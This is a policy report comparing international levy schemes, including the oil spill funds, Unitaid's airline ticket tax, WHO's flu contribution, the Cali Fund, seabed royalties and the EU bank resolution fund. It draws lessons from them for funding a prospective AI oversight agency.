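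The Assembly's main sanction is to delay payments to governments. It adopted the policy in 2008 and restated it in 2016 as Resolution 12, which covers any state with at least two reports outstanding or with a company at least two years behind on its contributions. After a spill, the 1992 Fund assesses claims from such a state's government but does not pay them until the government corrects the problem. It still pays fishermen and other private claimants. States in breach of their duties also cannot sit on the Executive Committee or nominate members of the Audit Body. On 28 February 2026, 15 states faced delayed payments and 36 could not stand for election, according to the IOPC Funds' *Report on the Applicability of 1992 Fund Resolution No12* (2026).

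The threat of withholding compensation puts little pressure on a government that doesn't expect a spill. In 2023 the Assembly therefore adopted Resolution 13, which allows the Director to estimate how much oil a country receives from trusted sources and invoice companies based on those estimates. In 2025 he focused on six states with long gaps in their reporting and invited them to correct his estimates. Panama submitted six years of missing reports that year, and Senegal also cleared a backlog. The new power may have helped, but the secretariat was also sending monthly reminders and meeting officials, so it is hard to know which of these prompted the reports.

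### Why companies and states accepted the scheme

In March 1967 the tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground off Cornwall and spilled more than 100,000 tonnes of crude oil. Maritime Cyprus' *OCIMF Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes how oil companies formed the Oil Companies International Marine Forum in response to public concern about pollution after the spill. Tanker owners and oil companies also set up voluntary compensation schemes called TOVALOP and CRISTAL. The industry was already used to sharing the cost of spills when the first treaty fund opened in 1978.

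On 29 November 1969, a conference of governments in Brussels adopted a convention on shipowners' liability and a resolution calling for a compensation fund (University of Oregon, *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund*). The preamble to the later fund treaty says it aims to compensate victims in full while relieving shipowners of some of their new financial burden (reprinted in Bundock, *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund*). Cargo owners would bear part of the cost.

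Shipowners kept a cap on their liability, and victims could still get compensation when the ship's insurance ran out. Oil companies gained less, but their costs were also limited. The Fund would pay only up to a maximum for each spill, and the companies would be paying for demonstrable damage. They also had reason to fear that governments angry about a spill could otherwise impose national rules that were worse for them.

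Shipowners and oil receivers still monitor how they divide the cost of claims. If either group bears more than 60% of it, corrective measures follow, according to the Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*.

### The slower history of the chemicals treaty

The Hazardous and Noxious Substances (HNS) Convention applies the same design to more than 2,000 other cargoes, including acids, fertilisers and liquefied gas. Governments adopted it in 1996 and revised it in 2010, but it has not yet entered into force. The shipowner would pay first, and a new HNS Fund would then collect from the companies that receive these cargoes. Claims for one incident would be capped at SDR 250 million, or about $360 million, according to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping (IMO, 2026).

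The treaty could not take effect until governments had counted the cargo. According to IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026), at least twelve states had to join, including four with large merchant fleets, and their reports had to show at least 40 million tonnes of contributing cargo in the previous year. Counting thousands of chemicals from many importers is harder than counting crude oil, and governments had to do this work years before anyone could receive compensation under the treaty.

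States also had a reason to wait for each other, because a country that joined early risked paying a large share of the first bills. The eight states that had joined by February 2026 had only 22 million tonnes between them. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden agreed to ratify together to spread the cost more fairly. They did so in April 2026, adding almost 28 million tonnes, according to IMO's *Ratifications to 2010 HNS Convention* (2026).

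The last condition for the treaty's entry into force was met on 29 May 2026, with cargo reports totalling 49.5 million tonnes. Finland joined a month later as the thirteenth member. The treaty will enter into force on 29 November 2027, according to the IOPC Funds' *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol* (2026), and the new fund will share the IOPC Funds' headquarters and Director. It is hard to tell how much of the delay came from the reporting duties and how much from states waiting for one another, but an AI levy treaty could face both problems. A minimum levy base would protect the first members from paying for everything, but it would also let a few states with large AI industries hold up the treaty by staying out.

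### How well the model fits AI

The oil funds need to invoice only a few hundred companies. An AI levy might involve even fewer, because few companies train frontier models or run the largest data centres. A threshold like the 150,000-tonne rule could exempt universities and small firms without reducing revenue much.

Oil and AI chips are both physically delivered, so an agency could compare what companies report with what suppliers ship. Measuring how much the chips are used is a separate problem because, unlike oil, they keep working for years after delivery. The oil funds can also use some rough rules, such as counting the same oil twice, because the charge is only a few pence a tonne. An AI levy could probably use similarly rough rules if its rate were very low.

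The Funds pay only for damage in member states, so a country that stays out gives up its right to compensation. The United States is not a member, and China takes part only on behalf of Hong Kong, but the Funds work without contributions from the United States or mainland China because they don't have to cover damage there. An AI agency would lack this leverage over governments, because if it prevented a serious accident, people in countries that had paid nothing would benefit too.

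The biggest difference is what the money is for. The IOPC Funds pay compensation; they don't inspect tankers or decide whether a refinery may open. An oil company might want the Funds to pay out less, but the Funds have no power over its business. An AI oversight agency might delay a developer's most valuable product while relying on that developer for much of its budget.

An AI agency asking for $100 million a year would also need the money before anything had gone wrong, so it would have to justify the request by the accidents it hoped to prevent. The General Fund is the closest parallel, because it pays for a permanent staff whether or not there is a spill, but that staff costs less than £6 million a year. When the Assembly asks for larger sums, it can point to a wrecked ship and, in the Philippines, to more than 40,000 claims from a single spill.

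## What did the airline ticket levy raise for Unitaid?

Unitaid, a health agency in Geneva that helps poorer countries obtain new medicines and tests, has received nearly $4 billion since 2006. Unitaid says more than two-thirds of its budget has come from levies, chiefly on airline tickets. It has never collected a levy itself. It relies on national governments to tax air passengers and pass on some of the money, whereas the oil funds invoice companies. France has provided about half of Unitaid's income. In 2025 France raised its ticket tax to yield roughly three times as much as in 2023, and stopped reserving any of the money for aid.

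### How the levy began

Silverman's *UNITAID Background* begins its account with two 2004 reports on "innovative financing", meaning ways of raising aid money outside ordinary budgets. A group led by Jean-Pierre Landau, a French official, wrote one of them for President Jacques Chirac. Chirac and Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, then promoted a tax on air tickets. According to *Amendement no I-1539 (Rect)*, by the French deputies Gouffier Valente, Berville and colleagues (2025), the two presidents argued that some of the gains from globalisation should pay for global problems.

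France hosted a conference in Paris to recruit other governments. According to the campaign group Transport & Environment, 13 countries, including Britain and Norway, had agreed to charge the tax before it began, and another 25 had agreed to contribute in other ways. On 2 June 2006, at a United Nations meeting on AIDS, Brazil, Chile, France and Norway drafted a declaration setting out what Unitaid would do. Britain became the fifth founder. France started charging passengers on 1 July, and 19 countries had taken first steps towards their own levies by September, UNAIDS reported.

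The levy went from first reports to first payments in about two years, while the chemicals treaty will have taken 31 years to enter into force. Governments could move quickly because they did not need a treaty. Brookings (2016) describes the charge as a domestic tax that participating countries agree to coordinate, since no global authority has the power to levy it or to allocate the proceeds. Because the tax was domestic, each country could also set its own rate, keep part of the money or drop out.

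### How the tax works in France

An airline adds the tax to the ticket price and owes it once the passenger boards. It reports its passenger numbers to the civil aviation authority every month or quarter, broken down by distance and class, and pays electronically. If an airline fails to report, the authority estimates the bill from the capacity of its aircraft and adds a penalty. These rules come from the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Notice explicative pour l’établissement de la déclaration pour le « tarif de solidarité »* (2026). A government could treat a cloud provider the same way, estimating its bill from the number of chips in its data centres if it fails to report.

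Counting passengers is simple, but the tax still needs rules for upgrades and connecting flights. If an airline moves someone to business class because economy is full, the economy rate applies, but the business rate applies if the passenger pays for the upgrade or uses loyalty points. Passengers changing planes in France are exempt, so someone flying from New York to Berlin via Paris does not owe the tax on the Berlin flight, though someone who starts in Paris does.

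For most of the levy's history, the aviation authority sent the development share to the Solidarity Fund for Development, an account at France's development agency (Leading Group, *Information sheet on the airline-ticket levy*, 2023). Unitaid shared this fund with other causes, including vaccines, climate finance and education.

| Flight and class | July 2006 | 2024 | Since March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
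| Within Europe, economy | €1 | €2.63 | €7.40 |
| Within Europe, business or first | €10 | €20.27 | €30 |
| Outside Europe, up to 5,500 km, economy | €4 | €7.51 | €15 |
| Outside Europe, up to 5,500 km, business or first | €40 | €63.07 | €80 |
| Over 5,500 km, economy | €4 | €7.51 | €40 |
| Over 5,500 km, business or first | €40 | €63.07 | €120 |

The steepest rise has been for passengers on hired business jets, who have had their own rates since March 2025 and now pay between €210 and €2,100 each. On scheduled flights, the largest proportional increase has been for long-haul economy passengers, who now pay ten times as much as they did in 2006.

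Between October and December 2024, several airlines charged passengers the increased rate while it was still only in a draft budget, according to *Taxe de solidarité sur les billets d’avion (TSBA)* (2025) by FNAUT, a federation of French transport users. The same could happen with an AI levy if cloud providers or developers collected it from their customers.

### What Unitaid received

*Treatment Plan Takes Off* (Godoy, 2006) reported that French officials expected the ticket levy to raise about $200 million a year and aimed eventually for €1 billion a year. According to Unitaid, the French levy had raised just over €1 billion in total by January 2013, or about €155 million a year. Annual revenue passed €1 billion in 2025, but by then France had stopped reserving any of it for aid.

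Fewer countries adopted the tax than had promised to. The Borgen Project, an anti-poverty group, lists only France, Chile, Madagascar, Mauritius, Niger and South Korea. Other lists are longer, perhaps because some count countries that passed a law but collected little. Norway, a founder of Unitaid, instead gives it part of its carbon tax revenue. Britain and Brazil are not on the Borgen Project's list, which suggests that they paid from their ordinary budgets. However, Global Policy Forum (2006) named Brazil among the countries already charging passengers.

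Philippe Douste-Blazy, a former French foreign minister who chaired Unitaid's board, once told reporters that ticket taxes in 15 countries had raised about $2 billion, according to KFF's *UNITAID Has Raised $2B Through Airline Tax Since 2006*. That figure may have been Unitaid's total income. In 2013 the French tax supplied about 70% of Unitaid's funding, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *Air ticket tax in France helps fight HIV/AIDS, TB and malaria* (2013). At that share, even if Unitaid had received all of the French tax, its income from all sources by then would have been only about €1.4 billion, or just under $2 billion.

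France has given $2 billion of the nearly $4 billion contributed to Unitaid, according to *L'aide publique au développement de la France en matière de santé*, by the French senators Canévet and Daubet (2026). If levies of all kinds supplied just over two-thirds of the total, they raised about $2.7 billion, which is consistent with the United Nations' figure of more than $2.5 billion from air tickets. The rest came from ordinary aid budgets and private donors. According to Unitaid, Japan, Spain and the Gates Foundation joined the founders as donors later, and Canada, Germany and others gave money during the Covid-19 pandemic.

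| French payments to Unitaid | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2024 | €640 million | €91 million |
| Pledge for 2023 to 2025 | €255 million | €85 million |
| Next three years, after a 22% cut | about €199 million | €66 million |

Unitaid has used this money to help cut the price of some HIV drugs from tens of thousands of dollars to $40 per patient per year, working with the Global Fund, a larger agency that fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Unitaid budgeted only $34.8 million for its own running costs in 2025, so most of its income can go to health projects. An AI oversight agency would instead spend most of its money on staff and computers, so a sudden cut in funding could force it to dismiss inspectors it had spent years recruiting.

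Unitaid also depends far more on one country than the oil funds do. France has supplied half of its money, while Indian companies, the largest group of oil receivers, account for only 17% of the oil. If one country provided half the budget of an AI oversight agency, a single budget vote there could leave much of the agency's work unfunded. That country might also be home to the developers the agency had to inspect.

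### How France ended the earmark

The French tax was a fixed-rate levy, so its revenue rose with the number of passengers. But Parliament capped the amount that could go to the solidarity fund for development, so extra passengers didn't increase the fund's income once it reached the cap. In 2023 the tax raised €436 million, of which no more than €210 million went to the fund, according to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house.

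The purpose of the tax had also widened. France added an environmental charge to it in 2020 and a contribution to the state budget in 2025. Supporters of the 2025 increase said that passengers should help repair the public finances. They expected it to raise another €1 billion a year, with €850 million from scheduled flights and €150 million from business aviation, according to a second amendment from the Assemblée nationale.

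In the same budget, Parliament abolished the solidarity fund, partly for legal reasons. A 2021 reform allows the state to earmark a tax for another body only if that body is a legal person and the tax is connected to its public duties. The fund was just an account, not a legal person, and the government did not see a direct enough link between aid and the taxes on flights and share trading that financed the fund. France's national auditors had also long wanted the fund inside the ordinary budget, where members of parliament could follow and control the spending. Canévet and Daubet accept this reasoning but point out that the budget line that replaced the fund has no performance indicators.

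Since March 2025, the first €270 million from the tax each year has gone to an agency that funds transport projects such as roads and railways. The rest goes to the general budget. *Premiers retours sur la hausse de TSBA de mars 2025* (Ministère de la Transition écologique, 2025) gives the civil aviation authority's estimate of annual revenue from scheduled flights, about €1.3 billion. None of the revenue is now reserved for global health. France still pays Unitaid from general revenue, but its average annual pledge for 2023 to 2025 is only about 6.5% of what the ticket tax now raises in a year.

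At first the government replaced the lost income in full, giving the new budget line the €738 million that the ticket tax and the financial transaction tax had been supplying to the fund. But ministers could now cut it like any other spending. Credits in France's main aid budget fell by 26% in 2025 and by 18% in 2026, according to Focus 2030's *Financement du développement* (2026). The campaign group ONE (2026) describes the loss of the solidarity taxes as part of France's retreat from global health, along with a cut of nearly 60% in France's pledge to the Global Fund.

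It is hard to know how much of this the earmark would have prevented. France began cutting aid in 2024, when the fund still existed. Canévet and Daubet cite projections that French aid will fall by 30% between 2023 and 2026, less than the falls of 37% expected for Germany and 45% for Britain. An earmark of €738 million might have protected part of the budget, but the government could still have cut the rest or asked Parliament to lower the cap.

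In October 2025, 31 deputies proposed an amendment to restore the link by sending France's development agency €738 million of the €1.447 billion they expected the ticket tax to raise. They argued that the plan satisfied the 2021 reform because the agency is a legal person and much of its work concerns climate change, to which aviation contributes. The amendment lapsed. Because of the 2021 reform, a French AI levy for international oversight might also have to pass through a French public body, and members of parliament could change that arrangement in any later budget.

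### Did the tax reduce air travel?

Airlines opposed the tax from the start, saying in 2006 that it hit them unfairly and would reduce tourism to developing countries. Douste-Blazy replied that such a tiny charge was unlikely to deter anyone. According to The Borgen Project, a French parliamentary report in 2011 found no harm to air traffic or airline jobs. Air passenger numbers in France rose 42% between 2010 and 2024, according to DG Trésor, the French Treasury. Traffic might have grown slightly faster without the tax, but one euro on a European ticket can't have made much difference.

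The 2025 increase was much larger. Airlines had long called the tax anti-competitive, and ch-aviation's *Air France says new tax will cost it 103mn* reported their objections again when Parliament approved it. The civil aviation authority found that most or all of the increase reached passengers through higher fares. It also compared the number of seats that airlines scheduled in 2025 with the year before:

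| Growth in scheduled seats | France | Rest of Europe |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 1.4% | 4.7% |
| July to September 2025 | 1.2% | 4.1% |

The tax probably explains some of this gap, but the authority could not separate its effect from other causes. The French economy was growing about half as fast as the European Union's. Ryanair closed its base in Bordeaux in late 2024, removing more than a million seats, and blamed costs at the airport. Without that closure, its French business would have followed about the same trend as its business elsewhere in Europe. EasyJet cut its French flights, while Wizz Air grew faster in France than in the rest of Europe. The study also covers only two full quarters after the tax increase, and airlines often need longer to move their aircraft.

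Flights from France by French business-jet operators fell by 21.8% in the third quarter, while those by foreign operators rose by 4%. Both groups have to pay the tax on the same terms, so the tax alone doesn't explain why French operators lost business to foreign ones.

In its early years, the ticket levy was small enough that few customers would notice it, which is somewhat reassuring for a government planning an AI levy. But the 2025 figures suggest that a treasury may later be tempted to raise such a tax well above the rate its original purpose required.

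### The new coalition on premium flyers

France, Kenya and Barbados set up the Global Solidarity Levies Task Force in 2023 to find new money for climate action and development. It has considered levies on several industries, and its co-lead Laurence Tubiana has also suggested taxing AI. Friederike Röder, the director of its secretariat, told Climate Home (republished by Changemakr Asia) that the task force began with aviation because countries can tax flights without an international agreement. France taxed flights this way in 2006.

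In June 2025 eight countries formed a coalition to tax business-class, first-class and private-jet passengers. CAPA's *Eight countries launch solidarity coalition for levies on premium flyers* names them as France, Kenya, Barbados, Spain, Somalia, Benin, Sierra Leone and Antigua and Barbuda. ATAG (2025), an aviation industry group, listed nine members by December, including the newcomers Djibouti and Nigeria, so at least one of the original eight was no longer on the list.

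Countries can join the coalition without first passing a tax. Members promised to work on "a better contribution of the aviation sector", with a focus on premium passengers. France already charges more for business class and private jets, but it introduced its current rates in March 2025, before the coalition existed. Spain had no ticket tax as of November 2025. No other member is known to have enacted a premium-flyer levy since joining.

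The sums that campaigners mention assume much wider participation. ESG News reports that Task Force research estimates worldwide levies could raise up to €37 billion a year from business- and first-class tickets and €41 billion from private-jet fuel. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, attacks the combined figure of €78 billion in a statement reprinted by Aviation & Defence Universe as *IATA comments on misguided solidarity levy proposal* (2025). Nine countries, most of them with small aviation markets, would raise only a fraction of that. The Climate Policy Initiative's *Solidarity Levies* (January 2026) still listed shipping, cryptocurrencies and plastics among the charges that need more technical work and international coordination.

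IATA (2025) argues that competition keeps airlines from making excessive profits. According to GreenAir News, it also says that aviation already has a climate financing scheme and that nothing guarantees governments would spend the new money on climate projects. The last objection is fair, because the coalition's plan would have governments direct "all or part" of the revenue to climate resilience and a fair transition, according to CAN Europe's *Premium flyers levy initiative COP30* (2025). France, the member with the longest experience of taxing flights for international causes, currently reserves none of the revenue for them.

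## By what other routes do international bodies collect from companies?

The oil funds invoice companies under a treaty, and Unitaid relies on governments to pass on what they collect from air passengers. At least five other arrangements charge companies for an international purpose, or try to. The Adaptation Fund, which pays for climate projects, takes a share of carbon credits, and the World Health Organization (WHO) charges the makers of flu vaccines and tests. The European Union's Single Resolution Fund collected about €78 billion from banks. The Cali Fund for biodiversity asks companies for voluntary payments and has received almost nothing. Governments have not yet agreed on royalties for mining the deep seabed.

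| Route | Legal basis | Levy base | Amount | Who sets it | If a company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation Fund | Kyoto Protocol and Paris Agreement | Carbon credits issued to projects | 2% under Kyoto, 5% under Paris | Governments in the treaty | It cannot, because the registry keeps the share |
| WHO influenza contribution | Resolution of WHO's member states, 2011 | Use of WHO's flu laboratory network | $28 million a year in total | WHO's member states | No fine, but the company still needs the network's viruses |
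| Cali Fund | Decision under the biodiversity convention, 2024 | Profit or revenue of companies that use genetic data | 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue | Governments in the convention | Nothing, except that it gets no certificate |
| Seabed royalties | UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | Minerals from the international seabed | Not agreed | Members of the International Seabed Authority | It could lose its contract, but may seek an American permit |
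| Single Resolution Fund | European Union law | Bank liabilities, adjusted for risk | At least 1% of guaranteed deposits, built up over eight years | An EU agency, within limits set by law | National authorities enforce payment |

### Carbon credits withheld at a registry

Under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, a project that cut emissions in a developing country could earn credits, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide. Companies and governments in richer countries bought these credits to help meet their own emissions limits. The Adaptation Fund received 2% of the credits issued, according to *Adaptation Fund*, a page from the UN's climate secretariat (UNFCCC). If a project earned 100,000 credits, its owner got 98,000 and the Fund got 2,000, so nobody had to bill the owner.

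The Fund received carbon credits instead of cash, so its income depended on the carbon price. The World Bank sold the credits for the Fund. Energy Risk's *Adaptation Fund sells first CERs* gives an average price of €12.17 for the first 600,000, or about €7.3 million in total. Prices stayed between €11 and €14 for more than two years, then began to fall in July 2011. The World Bank's *Presentation on CER Monetization* reports that the bank had sold 9.5 million credits by then at an average price of €12.59, but that the average fell to €8.71 for sales over the next three months.

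By 2015 a credit was worth between 40 and 50 cents. At 45 cents, the first 600,000 credits would have brought in €270,000, a fall of 96%. The World Bank's *Trustee Presentation* (2015) puts the Fund's earnings from credits that year, up to late summer, at about $3.5 million, of which €2.6 million was a premium over the market price. Most of the money therefore came from buyers paying more than they had to, which by then made the levy more like a collection for charity. The Fund could also draw on donations from governments.

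The Adaptation Fund is due to receive 5% of the credits from the carbon market created under Article 6.4 of the 2015 Paris Agreement, according to Climate Funds Update's *Adaptation Fund*. The higher share gives little protection against another collapse in prices. At 45 cents a credit, 5% would raise less than a tenth of what 2% raised at €12.17 for the same number of credits. In a decision reproduced by Gender Climate Tracker, governments have asked the Fund's board to prepare for "prompt monetization" of the credits.

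### Flu manufacturers and the virus network

WHO coordinates a worldwide network of laboratories that collects flu viruses and tracks how they change. Manufacturers depend on this work to update their vaccines and tests. In 2011 WHO's member states unanimously adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which requires vaccine, diagnostic and drug companies that use the network to make an annual "partnership contribution". The WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution* gives the total as $28 million a year. Most of the money helps countries prepare for a pandemic, and the rest funds pandemic response and the Framework's secretariat.

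Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, the World Health Organization (WHO) collects a yearly contribution from companies that make flu products. Member states set the total at half of what WHO's flu surveillance network cost to run, and this is divided among the companies. WHO uses a yearly questionnaire to identify which companies should pay. The Framework specifies only that the division should be transparent and fair and take account of each company's nature and capacity. In practice, companies with larger sales of flu products pay more.

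WHO had collected $350 million by the Framework's fifteenth year, according to its *15 years of PIP implementation*. That equals twelve and a half years at the full $28 million a year, so companies have paid most of what governments asked for. But the annual total has stayed the same while prices have risen, and it would cover less than a third of what the British and American AI testing institutes now receive together in a year.

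WHO also gets promises of goods. In more than 100 supply agreements, manufacturers and other recipients of virus samples have promised to help in a pandemic. WHO expects these agreements to provide about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production and 250,000 diagnostic kits. An AI agency could ask developers for similar commitments, such as staff and computing time during an emergency.

The Framework is a resolution and imposes no fines on companies that refuse to pay. Vaccine makers still have good reason to stay on friendly terms with a network whose viruses they need every year. But WHO could hardly cut off a manufacturer during a pandemic, when governments would want as much vaccine as possible. WHO would also lose some bargaining power if companies could design vaccines from published genetic sequences without requesting a sample.

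### The Cali Fund's voluntary formula

A drug company can already develop a profitable product from a genetic sequence without dealing with the country where the organism lives, because public databases hold sequences from plants, animals and microbes that anyone can download. The three main linked databases record 34 million downloads a year, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026).

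Governments set up the Cali Fund in 2024 to collect some of the profit companies make from genetic data and spend it on conservation. At least half the money is intended for Indigenous peoples and local communities. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), a company that uses genetic data should pay if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Public research institutions are exempt.

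The "indicative rate" is 1% of profit or 0.1% of revenue. A company with revenue of $10 billion and profit of $2 billion would owe $20 million based on profit or $10 million based on revenue. Governments did not specify which applies, so any company with a profit margin above 10% would presumably choose revenue. The list of sectors expected to pay includes AI services related to genetic data, so an international fund already asks some AI companies for a share of their income.

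Very few companies have paid into the Fund, whose designers had hoped for about $1 billion a year. UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026) shows $1,000 in contributions for 2025, all from TierraViva AI, a small British firm, plus $6.95 in interest. Asianet Newsable reports that the total had reached $10,588 by 10 November 2026, all from five small companies.

Estimates of what companies could pay vary widely, but all far exceed what the Fund has received. A London School of Economics study identified 21,690 potential contributors in 100 countries and calculated that they would pay about $3.65 billion a year at the suggested rates. Another estimate, which allows for uneven participation, is $929 million. According to UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target*, the research group Zero Carbon Analytics calculated that the 15 largest drug companies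 alone would have owed $756 million on their 2025 results. One percent of their combined profits of about $161 billion would have been more than twice that amount.

Each company can see that its rivals are not paying into the UN biodiversity fund. Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told The Straits Times (*Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*) that a company might well ask "why it should contribute when its competitors are not doing so". The 2024 decision on the fund only invites governments to encourage payment, and Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said that no country had passed or was discussing a law to do so.

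Some industries also object that the rates are too high for the amount of genetic data they use, according to Bob Kreiken, who advised the Dutch delegation at the 2026 biodiversity summit in Armenia (Kreiken, in *Terugblik CGN-deelname aan VN-biodiversiteitstop (COP17)*). The drug industry's international federation argues that the Fund overlaps with existing laws and that not every medicine relies on such data. It had lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the Fund's rationale, according to documents described in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026).

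A company that pays gets a certificate for that year, which exempts it from further payments under the scheme. But a country with its own rules on genetic resources may still demand money. Before they pay, companies want to know that national authorities will accept the certificate.

Governments confirmed the rates at the October 2026 summit and left several other rules for 2028, according to *Cop17*, a report in the Swedish trade magazine Miljö & Utveckling. The summit president's draft decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, published by the Convention on Biological Diversity, proposed issuing temporary certificates in the meantime. It would also have let the Fund distribute money before 2028 if it had collected $150 million, roughly 14,000 times what it had by November.

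The Cali Fund is less than two years old, and clearer rules might persuade some large companies to pay. WHO's experience suggests the lack of fines is only part of the problem. Flu manufacturers face no fines either, but they pay WHO millions of dollars a year to use a network they need. The Cali Fund has nothing to withhold from companies that don't pay, because the data is already free to everyone.

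### Royalties from the seabed

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor outside any country's jurisdiction. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals there are the common heritage of humankind, and companies that mine them will have to share the proceeds. The Authority is in a strong position to collect royalties because companies need a contract from it to mine. It has collected none yet because commercial mining has not begun.

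Members of the International Seabed Authority still disagree about the payment system. In March 2026 they discussed whether royalties should reflect environmental damage and whether companies should share their profits when they sell mining rights, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 11 March 2026* (2026). They also considered an "equalization measure", which would stop companies that pay little tax at home from gaining an advantage over those that pay more. A global AI levy would face the same problem if some developers already paid a national AI tax.

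Nauru, a Pacific island state that sponsors a mining company, tried to hurry the talks in 2021 by invoking a rule that gave the Authority two years to finish its regulations. The Authority's council again failed to finish them at its July 2026 meeting. Some mining companies and governments want to finish the regulations before deciding how to share the benefits of mining, but legal experts cited in *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing* argue that the Authority cannot lawfully approve any mining until it has made that decision.

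Companies can also apply to the United States, which never joined the Law of the Sea Convention and issues seabed permits under its own law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, is seeking American permits for areas that one of its subsidiaries is exploring under a contract with the Authority. The council extended that contract anyway, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). Members reaffirmed at the July session that only the Authority may regulate mining there, but this does not bind the United States.

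Private investors have been quicker than the International Seabed Authority to arrange a royalty on seabed mining. In April 2026 The Metals Company announced the stock market listing of a separate company that holds a 2% royalty on The Metals Company's most advanced seabed project, according to Global Mining Review's *Why 2026 will decide who governs the seabed*. If the project goes ahead under an American permit, investors could collect that royalty while the Authority receives nothing.

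### Bank contributions under European law

The Single Resolution Fund can compel banks to pay because it operates under European Union law. It helps authorities close or restructure a failing bank after shareholders and creditors have taken losses, so that taxpayers do not have to rescue it. A 2014 EU regulation gave banks in the participating countries until the end of 2023 to build the Fund up to at least 1% of guaranteed deposits. They met the target, and the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that runs the Fund, did not collect regular contributions in 2024.

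During those years the Board set an annual total and divided it among the banks. It took each bank's liabilities, minus capital and guaranteed deposits, and multiplied them by a figure between 0.8 and 1.5 depending on how risky the bank was. The riskiest banks could therefore pay almost twice as much as the safest banks of the same size. Small banks paid a flat sum of between €1,000 and €50,000. National authorities collected the money and transferred it to the Fund under a separate treaty.

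Banks had to pay, but they could challenge their bills in court. Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, a German bank, challenged its bill for 2017, and in July 2021 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Board's decision as it applied to that bank because the Board had not explained its calculation properly. The Board had difficulty explaining it because the risk adjustment compared each bank with the others, whose figures were confidential. The court let the Board keep individual banks' figures secret but required it to give banks more information in anonymized form.

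That solution suits a levy on thousands of banks better than a levy on a handful of AI developers. If an AI agency split its budget among developers in proportion to their revenue, a developer that knew the budget, its own revenue and its own bill could work out the payers' total revenue. For example, if the budget is $100 million and a developer with $5 billion in revenue is billed $50 million, the payers' revenue must total $10 billion. If there is only one other payer, the developer can tell that its rival's revenue is $5 billion. The agency could either publish every payer's revenue, as listed companies already do with their own, or sort developers into broad size bands so that bills don't reveal exact revenue.

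### What could an AI oversight agency withhold?

No global authority can tax companies the way the European Union can charge its banks. An AI agency would therefore need to control something developers want, or find governments willing to do so on its behalf.

Most obviously, the agency could charge for a certificate showing that a model has passed its tests. The Cali Fund's troubles suggest that a certificate is worth little unless national authorities recognise it. If the governments of several large markets banned the sale of uncertified frontier models, a developer would have to pay before it could sell there. Members would also have to reject certificates from rival bodies, or developers could shop around as seabed miners do. Because the agency would be selling approvals it was supposed to grant or refuse on the evidence, it would need to collect the fee whether or not a model passed.

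Controlling sales would not cover every dangerous model. A developer could use an uncertified model inside its own company, for example to speed up its research. Some developers release their models for anyone to download, and once copies have spread, the agency could not block access to them, just as the Cali Fund cannot block access to genetic sequences that are already public.

Chips are easier to withhold because only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Governments could require every large shipment to go through an international registry, which would release the chips only after the buyer had paid. This would resemble the Adaptation Fund's method, but the agency could ask for cash and so would not have to sell anything. However, the countries where the chips are designed and manufactured would have to cooperate, and a charge on new chips would miss those already in data centres.

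The agency could instead take its share as computing time. If cloud providers had to set aside 2% of their chip-hours, the agency could use some of them to test models. A fall in computing prices would then not reduce the number of tests it could run. The agency would still need cash for salaries, and it would have to use providers that do not develop frontier models in order to stay independent.

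WHO's arrangement suggests a gentler approach, in which an AI agency could collect reports of accidents, security flaws and new methods of attack from all its members and charge developers for access. Developers might willingly pay for warnings they could not get elsewhere. But withholding an urgent warning from a developer that had not paid would also put the public at risk. The agency would probably have to share urgent warnings with everyone and charge for less urgent services, such as detailed analysis or early access to its tests.

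## Why have proposals for global taxes failed?

Economists and UN officials have proposed worldwide taxes on currency trades, emails and ships' emissions, but none is in force. The main proposal that governments have adopted is a levy on airline tickets, which they imposed through national taxes. The other proposals have failed for several reasons, but in recent years the most important has been opposition from the United States, which has threatened to punish countries that go ahead.

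### Tobin's tax on currency trades

In the 1970s the Yale economist James Tobin proposed a small tax on foreign exchange transactions to discourage speculation. At a hypothetical rate of 0.1%, a speculator who bought and sold the same sum every working day would pay about 50% of it over a year, while a company that changed money once to build a factory abroad would pay 0.1%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Taxation and the United Nations* (2002), Tobin noted that the tax could also raise vast sums for international development. Supporters of aid have revived the idea many times since.

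The Tobin tax, a proposed tax on currency trades, failed without a veto because no country wanted to start alone. Banks can move currency trades to another financial centre much more easily than an oil company can move a refinery. France and Belgium passed laws that would tax currency trades only once other European countries did the same, but they never did.

### Congress and taxation by the United Nations

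In January 1996 Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then the UN Secretary-General, suggested that the organisation might raise some of its own money. At the end of 1995, only 94 of its 185 members had paid that year's dues in full, and governments owed almost $2.3 billion for the regular budget and peacekeeping. In a lecture at Oxford, he listed charges on currency trades, fossil fuels and international travel among the options. He left the choice to governments but told the BBC that a tax would mean the UN was no longer "under the daily financial will of the Member States".

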